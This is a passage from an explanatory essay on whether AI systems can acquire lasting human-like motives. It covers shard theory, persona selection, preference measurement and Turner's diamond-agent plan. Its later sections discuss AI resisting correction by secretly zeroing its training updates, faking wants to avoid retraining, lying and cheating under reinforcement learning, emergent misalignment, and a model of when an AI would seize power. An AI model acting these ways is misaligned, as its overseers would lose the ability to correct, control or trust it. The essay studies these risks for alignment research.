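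Byrnes doubts that curiosity is enough. A purely curious agent could spend its life studying patterns in pebbles or an endless mathematical sequence in its own head, so he would add a drive to attend to people and language. He thinks empowerment doesn't need to be a separate drive, since an agent with almost any goal will work out that power is useful. He also doesn't think empowerment explains revenge, because people often sacrifice everything else they want for revenge, even when they know it will leave them with less power.

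The two disagree less than they first seem to. The commenter grants that anger and empathy rest on innate circuits, and that curiosity and empowerment are completely unsafe without those circuits. The claim that simple drives suffice is therefore about capability. Worryingly, it implies that an outer loop rewarding capability will reliably find curiosity and the pursuit of power, while empathy will appear only if someone adds it or selects for it.

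### Selection by other agents

Some researchers have proposed selecting for empathy by recreating the social conditions that favoured it. A result from evolutionary biology states what those conditions must achieve. Suppose helping costs the helper c and gives its partner a benefit of B. If helpers meet other helpers with probability p, and selfish agents meet helpers with probability q, then the advantage of being a helper is

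b = B × (p − q) − c

This quantity is b in the toy case. Suppose the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. If everyone meets at random, p and q are equal and b is −1. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, b is 0.8, and the outer loop will create a drive to help. Wang and colleagues changed the sign the same way, by matching cooperative agents with one another.

People recognise their relatives, remember who cheated, gossip about it, and can choose whom to deal with. A simulation could include all of these abilities. Its designers could also do things that nature cannot, such as letting agents inspect parts of one another's reasoning before deciding whether to cooperate, or giving partners exactly the same interests. They would have to watch which signs agents used to decide whom to help. If every enemy in the simulation looked alike, agents could evolve to help anything that looked different. They might then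 help people, but not because they cared about them.

One proposal, about judging character, starts from the claim that people without real concern for others seldom manage to behave just like everyone else until betrayal would benefit them most. They tend to give themselves away, sometimes even in an interview that they know is a test, and some investors seem very good at spotting dishonest founders. This may be because people evolved among others about as clever as themselves. When others are good at detecting pretence, the easiest way to seem trustworthy may be to be trustworthy. The explanation resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's account of honesty, which relies on the shortage of genes, but adds pressure from other people.

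A designer could try to recreate this contest by evolving agents that depend on being chosen as partners and judges that choose them, but keeping the two balanced would be hard. If the judges are too weak, agents that fake concern are chosen as often as agents that have it, and the agents that have it also spend effort helping when nobody is looking. The judges would have to improve as fast as the agents, and at some point they would need to be better than people at telling whether an agent means what it says.

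## Human-like motives learned from human text

Evolving agents with real concern for others would take many simulated lifetimes and judges that are hard to fool. Language models may offer an easier route. People have written an enormous amount about what they want and why, and a network that learns to predict this text might acquire human-like motives without any innate drives. If it does, developers would not need to find the right rewards before starting.

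### Four things that can look like a motive

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained only to predict text. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. The network had to keep track of what David wanted to write this, but this does not imply that the network wanted the job.

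Someone who claims that a model has picked up David's ambition could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can describe the motive | It explains why David wrote a lukewarm reference |
| It can play a character who has the motive | It writes David's emails so that they hold Linda back |
| An internal representation of the motive steers it | Weakening its representation of ambition makes the emails more generous |
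| It keeps the motive across contexts | It puts its own advancement first in other tasks, when nobody has mentioned David and doing so lowers its score |

Language models can easily describe and play characters, but these abilities are weak evidence of the models' own motives. An actor, for example, can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

Even a motive that steers a model across contexts would differ from a shard in how it formed. The juice shard was strengthened when the baby got juice, whereas the network's model of ambition was strengthened when the network predicted the next word correctly, whether or not David got the job. A motive learned from text alone is therefore not strictly a shard, though it might work like one.

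### Whether human values come from language too

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that people get most of their values in a similar way. He accepts that reward forms simple habits, but thinks innate rewards give little guidance once a person is fed and safe. The person then uses a model of the world, learned by prediction and mostly from their culture, to work out what they should do.

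On his account, children hear adults teach values and judge one another by them, so a brain that learns to predict what people say forms clear concepts of honesty and fairness. Praise and blame attach reward to those concepts. A person can then plan by imagining what an honest person would do. The concept of honesty can also act as a reward itself and train new habits.

Reward also spreads between concepts that the brain represents similarly. A simplified version is

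value of B = value of A × overlap between A and B

Suppose someone values a party's housing policy at 1 and has hardly thought about its farming policy. If the two concepts overlap by 0.1, the farming policy is worth 0.1 to them. A year of news reports that mention both policies together might raise the overlap to 0.6, and the farming policy would then be worth 0.6 to them, although it has never brought them any reward. Millidge thinks this is why logically unrelated political opinions go together, and why propaganda works by repetition.

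This offers an answer to one objection to shard theory, that thinking and reading can change what people want without any reward in between. Prediction moves the concepts closer together without any change in the rewards, whereas in the example of the pouch and the blue wall, reward changed the weights while the features stayed fixed.

Millidge calls his account speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". Byrnes objected to the idea that innate rewards become mostly inactive once basic needs are met. A person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress their friends, and Byrnes puts that reward in the same category as food. Millidge agreed that status brings innate reward, but argued that learned values shape how people pursue it. If both are right, culture strongly influences what people care about, while innate drives still supply much of the motivation.

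Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and leave reward out altogether. They model a person as a network that completes patterns as a language model does. The person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? In symbols,

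action ~ p(action | memories, situation)

which means that the network picks an action according to how likely it is to come next. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. No part of the calculation says how good an apple is.

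The theory easily explains why a vegan might lose interest in steak within a week, which is hard for shard theory to explain. She thinks of herself as a vegan, and vegans don't order steak. The theory also explains tastes that follow behaviour. Someone who remembers often listening happily to folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it. Leibo and colleagues quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

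Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain everything a reward theory can, since a strong enough network given the text "the goal of this game is to maximize r" will choose the action that maximizes r. They consider their theory simpler because nobody has to specify a reward function. But a theory that can reproduce any rival's predictions is hard to refute, and they do not claim that reward theories fit the evidence worse. They also acknowledge that their theory has no obvious role for dopamine, which many neuroscientists connect with reward learning.

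The salt-deprived rats are harder for the theory to explain. Every memory the rats had of the salt lever was unpleasant, so completing the pattern of their past would have kept them away from it. The theory allows for influences that are not social, such as the pain of touching fire, and a need for salt could be another. The theory would then include an innate source of value again, though not necessarily a single number to maximize.

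### Why people imitate one another

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people imitate differently from language models. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Seeing that the next letter is "a" makes the network more likely to output "a", so an observation turns directly into behaviour. A person who hears a word learns to predict a sound, which is different from a command to move the tongue. They copy the speaker only if they want to, consciously or not. Teenagers are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

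Byrnes also imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer without social drives would learn how to get ice cream and what Ahmed wants, but would gain no new desire. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps with pity or scorn. Byrnes thinks that human writing contains so much kindness because the people who write it have social drives, and that a language model copies the results of those drives without having them.

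One reader asked whether children might absorb kindness from the people around them without reward, as they absorb grammar. Byrnes replied that no culture exists where people are kind only because unkindness has never occurred to them, so kindness must be a choice that depends on what people want. This argument is convincing for kindness but less so for habits such as how close to stand to someone, which people pick up without knowing there is a rule. The reader conceded the main point but still suspected that early imitation shapes later social drives.

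This dispute matters much less for machines, because a language model might get human-like motives from text even if Millidge and Leibo are entirely wrong about children. Byrnes agrees that language models imitate directly, and he counts Claude's apparent niceness as some evidence that current models are not secretly ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he notes that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned from people who have it. Pessimists answer that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful.

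### How much reinforcement learning can undo

Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with a partly invented example, the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from people's or AI systems' ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

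Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later stages together multiply it by 300. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly selects among patterns the model learned from text.

But a factor of 300 is enough to change a model's motives. Suppose a ruthless character produces one in a thousand of the pretrained model's answers. If later training favours that character over the others by a factor of 300, the character will produce about 23% of the model's answers.

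Byrnes worries that training could favour conditional kindness. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would end as soon as betrayal became advantageous, and grumpy or incoherent behaviour. Rewarding pleasant answers removes most of the grumpy behaviour but strengthens both sorts of kindness equally, because raters can't tell them apart. Rewarding success at tasks by any means then favours the conditional kindness. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks, which developers can repair, but he does not know whether better tasks would remove the problem completely.

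Comparisons between models provide a little evidence. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had models play standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated excessively by human standards and responded little to incentives. o3-mini, which its developers had trained to reason through problems, came closer to maximizing its own payoff. This fits Byrnes's account, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's weak response to incentives is also ambiguous, because it might reflect either a commitment to cooperating or a failure to take the payoffs into account.

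The online essay *should we train llms to be human* cites a 2026 finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training, the stages after pretraining, makes models' responses less human-like. This doesn't necessarily mean that models lose good motives, since developers may have deliberately trained away common human traits such as impatience and inconsistency.

Byrnes extends his argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in his 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress as humanity has, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this decision must ultimately depend on which ideas achieve the models' goals, and that choosing ideas this way would, over the centuries, dilute whatever the models had learned from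 human text.

A commenter objected that people also keep the ideas that work, yet social instincts have stopped most of them from becoming ruthless, and a good enough imitation of people might include those instincts. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month learning an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate his learning process in a form that carries over to new subjects. They disagree, then, partly about whether prediction can capture human learning. Another objection was that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so the claim that models get their abilities mainly from text may soon stop being true. If it does, Byrnes thinks people should worry more about language models.

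### Training that changes a model's character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. When developers train the model on a reply, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would give it. In symbols,

P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

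This has the same form as Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, with whole characters in place of single motives. Suppose the training data contain replies with security flaws that nobody asked for, and only three characters are possible:

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of adding a flaw | After one flawed reply | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 1% | 21% | 1% |
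| Careless helper | 8% | 30% | 56% | 59% |
| Saboteur | 2% | 50% | 23% | 41% |

If the user explicitly asks for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters might provide it equally often. In that case, the reply isn't evidence about which character is speaking, so the probabilities don't change.

Marks and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. When researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Another model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

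Simple statements can also change behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This is hard to explain by reinforcement of past behaviour, because they had never trained the model on examples of German replies.

These results fit a change of role better than the growth of a shard. A shard for adding security flaws should be most active during programming. A shard theorist could reply that it also activates elsewhere because every conversation shares the feature "the Assistant is answering", just as the toy chest shared a blue wall with the juice. If the user explicitly asked for flaws, training would tie the shard partly to that request, which would limit its spread. But this does not explain why a model trained on insecure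 code begins to talk about ruling the world. If the model has taken on the role of a saboteur, such talk is to be expected, because saboteurs in human writing often have other bad intentions.

A model that plays a villain in conversation, for example by talking about taking over the world, may not pursue a villain's plans over a long task. If further training on a narrow set of programming examples can easily replace the model's earlier, kinder motives, that is also evidence that the model did not hold them firmly.

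Some odd behaviour is almost certainly role-play. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. No model has a body, so these replies must come from human text.

Other behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the opening of its reasoning, in which it warned itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers had told the model that it had a secret goal, so it supplied a familiar one. The result therefore provides no evidence of a hidden desire for paperclips.

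### Representations of traits and emotions

Researchers can test the third claim in the table, that an internal representation steers the model, by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behavior changes. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, few of which are active at once. Marks and colleagues describe work by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were strongly active on text where people showed those traits. Adding one of these features to the model's activity made the Assistant show the same trait. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work afterwards, which suggests that post-training mostly reuses concepts from human text instead of building new ones.

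Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's explanation, given in a summary of the same title for general readers, is that training pushes models to act as a character with human-like traits, and that models also form general representations of the concepts behind their actions. They may therefore develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

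The experiments on traits provide the same sort of evidence as the maze study, where changing the cheese channels changed the network's route. Unlike a questionnaire, they show that a representation can cause behaviour. They do not settle whether the model has the motive or only plays someone who does. A novelist uses the same concept of anger for every angry character, and a model needs a concept of fear to predict the next sentence in a story about a frightened child. To support the claim that the model has a lasting motive, researchers would have to find that the representation becomes active when the Assistant's own aims are at stake, even without emotional words in the prompt, and that it changes the Assistant's decisions as well as its tone.

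Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour while playing Pokémon comes closer to this. Its developers reported that the model sometimes expressed panic during the game, and that its reasoning and decisions were worse when it did. Reward for playing well is very unlikely to have taught it to panic, so the reaction probably came from human text. But a difficult position could cause both the panic and the bad decisions, so the report does not show that the panic led to the bad decisions.

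### Asking models what they prefer

A more direct approach is to offer a model many pairs of outcomes and record its choices. Researchers can then look for a set of numbers u, one for each outcome, such that

P(choosing A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the model chooses A 73% of the time, u_A is greater than u_B by 1. If one set of numbers also predicts choices the researchers have not yet tested, the model's answers are coherent.

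The method can easily measure the order of the options instead of the model's preferences. Suppose a model has no preference between A and B but picks whichever comes first 73% of the time. If the researchers always list A first, they will find a difference of 1 between the two. Reversing the order in half of the questions brings the difference back to zero. Leibo and colleagues also think that choosing between pairs and ranking a full list would probably give different results, because both people and language models respond to order and framing.

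Developers also influence how models talk about themselves. Some have trained models not to claim any preferences, feelings or opinions. A model's answer to "What do you want?" may therefore show what its developers wanted it to say. A model that knows what people usually prefer can also answer coherently as a typical person would, without having the motives it describes.

Even if the answers were sincere, their coherence would not be clear evidence of human-like motives, because people's choices can be incoherent. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a person choosing a holiday. Between a beach and mountains, the person thinks about their health and picks the beach. Between mountains and a foreign city, they think about adventure and pick the mountains. Between the city and the beach, they think about learning and pick the city. No fixed set of utilities can describe these choices, because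 the beach would have to rank above the mountains, the mountains above the city, and the city above the beach.

Someone with several shards might choose incoherently, because each pair of options can activate a different want. Perfectly coherent answers would therefore be evidence for a single utility function rather than shards. Incoherent answers could come from shards or from careless measurement, and researchers can distinguish the two by testing what changes the choice. If a reminder of a tiring week makes the beach more attractive, the choice depends on something relevant to a want for rest, whereas a change caused by swapping the order of the options is a measurement artefact.

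Researchers could also give the choices consequences. They might let a model choose between two tasks, make it carry out its choice, and vary how many points it loses by choosing the task that matches its stated preference. If the model kept choosing that task despite the lost points, across different wordings and settings, that would be better evidence of a motive than any number of hypothetical answers.

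### Separating text from innate reward

A motive from text and a motive with an innate reward behind it could look the same for a long time. They should differ when reinforcement learning makes the motive costly and then stops. Suppose an agent helps others with probability π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). On average, policy-gradient training changes θ by

θ ← θ + α(k − c)π(1 − π)

where α is the step size, c is the task reward the agent loses by helping, and k is an innate reward for helping. An agent that learned to help only from text has k = 0. Suppose both agents start at θ = 2 and train for 225 steps with c = 1, then for another 225 with c = 0. With α = 0.1 and k = 0.4 for the agent with an innate reward, the results are:

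| Source of the motive | Helps at the start | After helping is costly | After helping is free again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Text and an innate reward | 88% | 37% | 81% |

The agent with an innate reward and the agent that learned only from text both help less while helping puts them at a disadvantage. Once that disadvantage is gone, the innate reward rebuilds the first agent's motive to help, but the second agent has no such reward to rebuild its own.

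A real language model might do better than the first row, because training could make it less helpful in one kind of task and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. It might also become helpful again after reading a description of itself as helpful, much as the model in the Pangolin experiment learned to answer in German. Researchers should therefore test whether the motive returns through experience, without such a description. They would also need a second group of models with the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks where helping doesn't reduce the reward, since long training might weaken the motive even without a penalty.

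Researchers could also vary the text, training one model on ordinary writing and another on writing with every expression of, say, gratitude removed. They would have to remove more than the word itself, because people often show gratitude without naming it, for instance by bringing soup to a neighbour who once fixed their roof. They would then give both models the same later training in a world where others sometimes do them favours. If gratitude comes from imitation, only the model that read about it should show it. If the other model also starts returning favours to its own disadvantage, the researchers would have to look for the cause in its rewards.

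## Whether human-like goals would make an AI safe

Even if developers could give an AI lasting human-like motives, whether from innate rewards, text or both, it might still be dangerous. People with ordinary human motives have committed terrible crimes, and none of them had the abilities that a superintelligent machine might have.

### The argument from the human example

People are the only known general intelligences, and nearly all of them come to care about someone else. They mostly keep caring as they learn more. For example, a medical student who learns that bodies are made of cells does not stop caring about patients. People also want many things at once, so few of them pursue any one thing without limit. An AI that formed its goals in a similar way might share these features.

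In a related argument, Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) says that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, a sufficiently human-like machine probably is too, and if they aren't, things will go badly whatever anyone builds. This supports copying people only if the copy is close enough. Byrnes points out that a machine would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour. He adds that some people make the world's problems worse, so designers would also need to know why adults end up with such different motives.

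How reliably people care about others depends on who the others are. Almost all parents love their children, but concern for strangers is weaker, and concern for farm animals is weaker still. Psychopathy shows that a human brain can develop with very little concern for anyone. A machine would have to care about humans, who are a different species to it, and human concern is least reliable toward other species.

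The comments on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares's reply to a plan of Turner's, offer some evidence on whether motives last. One commenter doubted that people would stop having children as they became smarter and more powerful just because evolution had also made them curious. Another answered that something like this is already happening. People with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The first commenter replied that very few people in rich countries give up having children for the sake of education. Parents with small families don't seem to love their children any less, so the motive to care for existing children has lasted better than the tendency to have many. Designers would need to know in advance which of a machine's motives would last through similar changes.

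The hope that many goals make an agent less extreme holds only under certain conditions. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between people, who get y, and its other projects, which get x. If each extra unit matters less to it than the one before, it might maximise

0.9 × log x + 0.1 × log y

and would then give people 10 units. If each extra unit matters as much as the one before, it maximises 0.9x + 0.1y and gives people nothing. It also gives them nothing if none of its goals concerns people, however many goals it has.

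Yudkowsky and Soares think that having many goals makes an AI more dangerous. They argue that at least one of those goals is likely to be open-ended, meaning that the AI could always satisfy it slightly better by using more matter and energy. If each of twenty goals independently has a 10% chance of being open-ended, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the conclusion in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that one such goal would give an AI some reason to seize power, but argues that the AI's other motives might still outweigh that reason.

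### Leaving out the worst drives

People also want status and revenge, and some enjoy dominating others, but designers would not have to copy all of these motives. Byrnes's account includes a switch between friend and enemy, and designers could fix it permanently on "friend" so that the machine never got a reward from hurting anyone. Byrnes thinks such a machine could still stand up to a bully, since it would sympathise with the victims and could plan how to protect them. Designers might also leave out whatever makes toddlers suddenly refuse everything their parents ask.

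Human drives may be hard to separate, though. Byrnes thinks people understand one another's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine that could not feel spite might fail to recognise it in people. He suggests that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to recognise it.

Leaving out a good drive could be more dangerous. With Sympathy Reward alone, a powerful machine might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. In people, Approval Reward counters this by leading them to respect other people's preferences and take pride in following social norms. But a machine with only Approval Reward might brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so they could admire it even more. Byrnes therefore wants both drives, in the right proportion. Very strong sympathy would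 overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so he expects some strength in between to work, though nobody knows what it is.

Pope told Filan that he would rather reproduce the process behind human values than list the values. To explain why, he mentioned Yudkowsky's example of an AI that has every human value except a dislike of boredom. Such an AI might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

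A partial copy of human motivation could be worse than none. A machine with no interest in people might kill them for their resources, but it would have no reason to keep them alive in misery. A machine that saw others as friends or enemies, as humans do, could have such a reason, especially if it lacked the cues that usually lead people to treat one another as friends. Sympathy that spread too widely could also do harm. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that spends resources people need on the welfare of teddy bears.

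### Power and being watched

Human decency developed among people who could catch and punish one another. The 2026 post *endogenous alignment* describes how social pressure works within one lifetime. Children want love and trust, so adults can teach them how to behave. When they grow up, they mostly control themselves, often through fear, shame or guilt, and society locks up those who seriously misbehave. The post argues that current AIs lack motives of this kind, although one group, Softmax, is trying to give AIs the instincts that make children teachable.

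An AI that nobody could lock up would have much less to fear. Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI tries to seize power: how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes the means, how much it would mind failing, and how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option. In a simplified version, the AI makes the attempt if

p × gain − (1 − p) × cost of failure − dislike of the means > satisfaction

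where p is its chance of success. Suppose the gain is 10, the cost of failure is 20 and satisfaction is 2. The table gives the left-hand side for two AIs.

| Dislike of the means | 50% chance of success | 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 (does not try) | 8.7 (tries) |
| 12 | −17 (does not try) | −2.3 (does not try) |

Both AIs behave well while success is uncertain, so their developers could not tell them apart by watching them. Once success is almost certain, only the AI that strongly dislikes the means still behaves well.

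Byrnes wavers on which of these AIs people resemble. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, so his honesty might depend on some chance of discovery, and a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would discover. But he also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly takes pride in being honest. People can also care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them.

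Many rulers with unchecked power have behaved terribly. Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while holding a great deal of power in Singapore for thirty years, though that power was not absolute. Rulers are also unrepresentative of people in general, because people who want power are more likely to get it.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives can survive extreme inequality, but only if they form in the right way. Someone might become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts, or because they love wine and so come to admire other people who love it. He thinks honesty is more likely to last if it forms the second way, starting from a love of the thing itself. A machine that innately disliked confusion might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. A machine that started by wanting people's approval would probably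 learn to seem honest first, as a child may learn not to get caught before learning not to mislead.

### Turner's plan for an agent that values diamonds

Turner described how a chosen motive might form and survive in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. In his story the agent kills everyone, which he allows because the only aim is an agent that wants diamonds and produces a lot of them. He offers the story as a plausible template, with many invented details, and its main steps are:

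1. Pretraining. A network learns about the world by predicting text, images and other data, including more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end it has a concept of a diamond and sometimes approaches one.

2. Early reward. The trainers reward the agent for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things. They choose the other things to rule out simpler wants.

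3. Growth of the diamond shard. The agent works through harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and finds a diamond at the end of each. Many shards grow, but the diamond shard grows most because every reward involves a diamond.

4. Self-protection. The agent learns to predict how training will change it. If it mainly wants diamonds, it rejects any plan that would make it want them less, because that plan would lead to fewer diamonds.

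The second step works by contrast, as these examples based on Turner's list show.

| What the agent sees | Reward for approaching | Simpler want that this discourages |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | None |
| A sapphire | Negative | Approaching gems |
| A white, shiny object | Negative | Approaching shiny things |
| A small object | Negative | Approaching small things |
| Five chairs | Negative | Approaching any object |

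This has to happen early, while the agent still knows nothing about its training. A more sophisticated agent that wanted shiny things might approach only diamonds so that its trainers would not change what it wants.

Later, the trainers offer the agent gambles. They might penalise it for choosing two certain diamonds and reward it for choosing a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so these rewards favour the parts of the diamond shard that seek more diamonds overall. Turner doesn't think anyone has to define a diamond exactly. The more closely something matches the agent's concept of a diamond, the more strongly the shard pushes the agent towards it, so the agent ends up seeking typical diamonds.

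The agent also acquires weaker shards for games, reward and human approval. Another forms for power, which helps with so many tasks that the agent comes to want it for its own sake. At first these shards interfere with one another. The agent might stop to look at a nearby diamond and lose the chance to collect a hundred others, although it could have collected those first and then come back. Turner expects the agent to remove such conflicts by redesigning itself, and eventually to follow a single utility function. If he is right, having many partial goals might keep an AI moderate only until it was clever enough to reconcile them.

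### Soares's reply

Soares doubts that rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds would make it generally intelligent. He argues that the trainers would have to reward thinking to make the agent think, and that it would then acquire goals such as understanding the world. Turner replies that chess and difficult mazes already require thought, and that he doesn't mind if the agent also values understanding. Soares also expects the agent to value things associated with diamonds, such as glitter or being near a diamond. Turner considers this one of the main risks, but thinks fairly simple changes to training might solve it. He also sees no harm in the agent wanting other things as long as it strongly wants diamonds.

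A deeper disagreement concerns what happens when the agent examines its own wants. Soares points out that most people probably could not kill 100,000 people one after another, but could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about nearby ones. The strength of a feeling does not reliably predict the result of this reflection. A person might greatly enjoy mocking their opponents, feel only slightly uneasy about it, and decide on reflection that the unease was right.

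Turner answers that an agent that mainly wants diamonds would not choose new values that lead to fewer diamonds. He grants that this needs much more work, including a mathematical theory of how coalitions of shards behave. One commenter thought the outcome would depend on which shards are most closely tied to the agent's planning. The agent might treat the others as mere urges, as a person can want ice cream whenever they see it without thinking that eating it is morally important.

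For example, this could defeat a strong diamond shard if a proposed redesign would remove the agent's desire for diamonds and leave more resources for its other desires.

| Want | Strength beside a diamond | Strength while redesigning itself |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 5 | 2 |
| Power | 1 | 2 |
| Understanding | 1 | 3 |

The diamond shard would block the redesign by 5 to 2 if the agent were beside a diamond, but the other two shards would outbid it by the same margin while the agent was redesigning itself. Turner's reply depends on the diamond shard also being strong during reflection, which he expects broad training to achieve. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the agent when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That might help, but an agent that can reason about its values may also know which conclusion its trainers want to hear.

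The agent's picture of the world could change too. Turner asks what would happen to a desire to be near diamonds if the agent believed it was a robot and then discovered that it was running on many computers in different places. Human experience provides little evidence about changes this large. Byrnes cites Wei Dai's observation that someone who loses their faith in God still believes in themselves, other people and ordinary matter. Coming to see the world as nothing but particles would be much more drastic. The medical student learns about cells but still thinks of patients as people, so this example doesn't show much about how a machine's concern for people would survive such a change. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith discusses a related problem, that AIs will face philosophical questions people can't answer for them.

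Soares also objects that even a partial success would not teach researchers a general way to direct a mind toward a chosen goal. Turner compares this to computer vision, where training deep networks was good advice even though nobody knew how the trained networks would work inside. But researchers could test a vision system on new pictures before relying on it. They could probably also test the first steps of Turner's plan in weaker systems, because he expects the diamond concept and shard to form long before superintelligence. One commenter suggested training a million agents with different innate rewards and studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, but worried that the agents that seemed closest might just be the best at deception. The later steps are hard to test because they depend on abilities that weaker systems lack.

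### Value drift

Value drift is a change over time in what an agent wants. People welcome some changes to themselves and resist others. Pope told Filan that a programmer who knows Python might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript, but would want to remain a good person. An agent that wants to protect a value also has to predict what would change it. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag without eating any.

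A machine might be worse than people at such predictions. Pope said that ChatGPT was often completely wrong when asked how it thinks, although its answers could still be useful evidence. Turner expects a much more capable agent to have advantages over people, such as being able to inspect its own weights, test a change on a copy of itself, and go back to an earlier version if it disliked the result. He suggests that it could also secretly set its step size to zero, so that an unwanted training update would have no effect. An agent with a bad value could use the same method to stop its developers from correcting it.

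Some drift might be too gradual for any shard to oppose. Byrnes imagines a machine that wants people to be happy and respects social norms. It could slowly change the norms until people accepted a life of artificial bliss, without ever breaking the norms of the time. But he adds that a machine that plans decades ahead should notice the pattern and could decide that it was wrong, whereas human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it.

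Designers could try to make some of an AI's values permanent, such as the belief that torture is bad. Byrnes thinks this might prevent moral progress and leave the AI with values that no longer fit a very different world. If all its values can change, designers cannot predict what it will want later. He finds both options unacceptable but leans towards allowing change, as human societies do, and trusting the AI to protect what matters to it.

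Pope's worry about private moral reflection makes that trust harder to justify. A student might read philosophy, conclude that only pleasure matters, and behave as politely as before until a rare decision revealed the change. Someone raised in a slaveholding society might come to oppose slavery through the same kind of private reflection. If developers let an AI's values change only during training steps they can inspect, they would find drift easier to detect, but the AI would have less chance to improve on what they taught it.

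### Obedience, care and being understood

An AI with human-like goals might obey people, care about them or be easy for them to understand, and any one of these could be true without the others. Suppose a smoker asks a household robot to buy cigarettes. An obedient robot would buy them, but one that cares about the smoker might refuse, or even throw away the cigarettes already in the house. If the robot's motives are easy to understand, the smoker at least knows beforehand what it will do.

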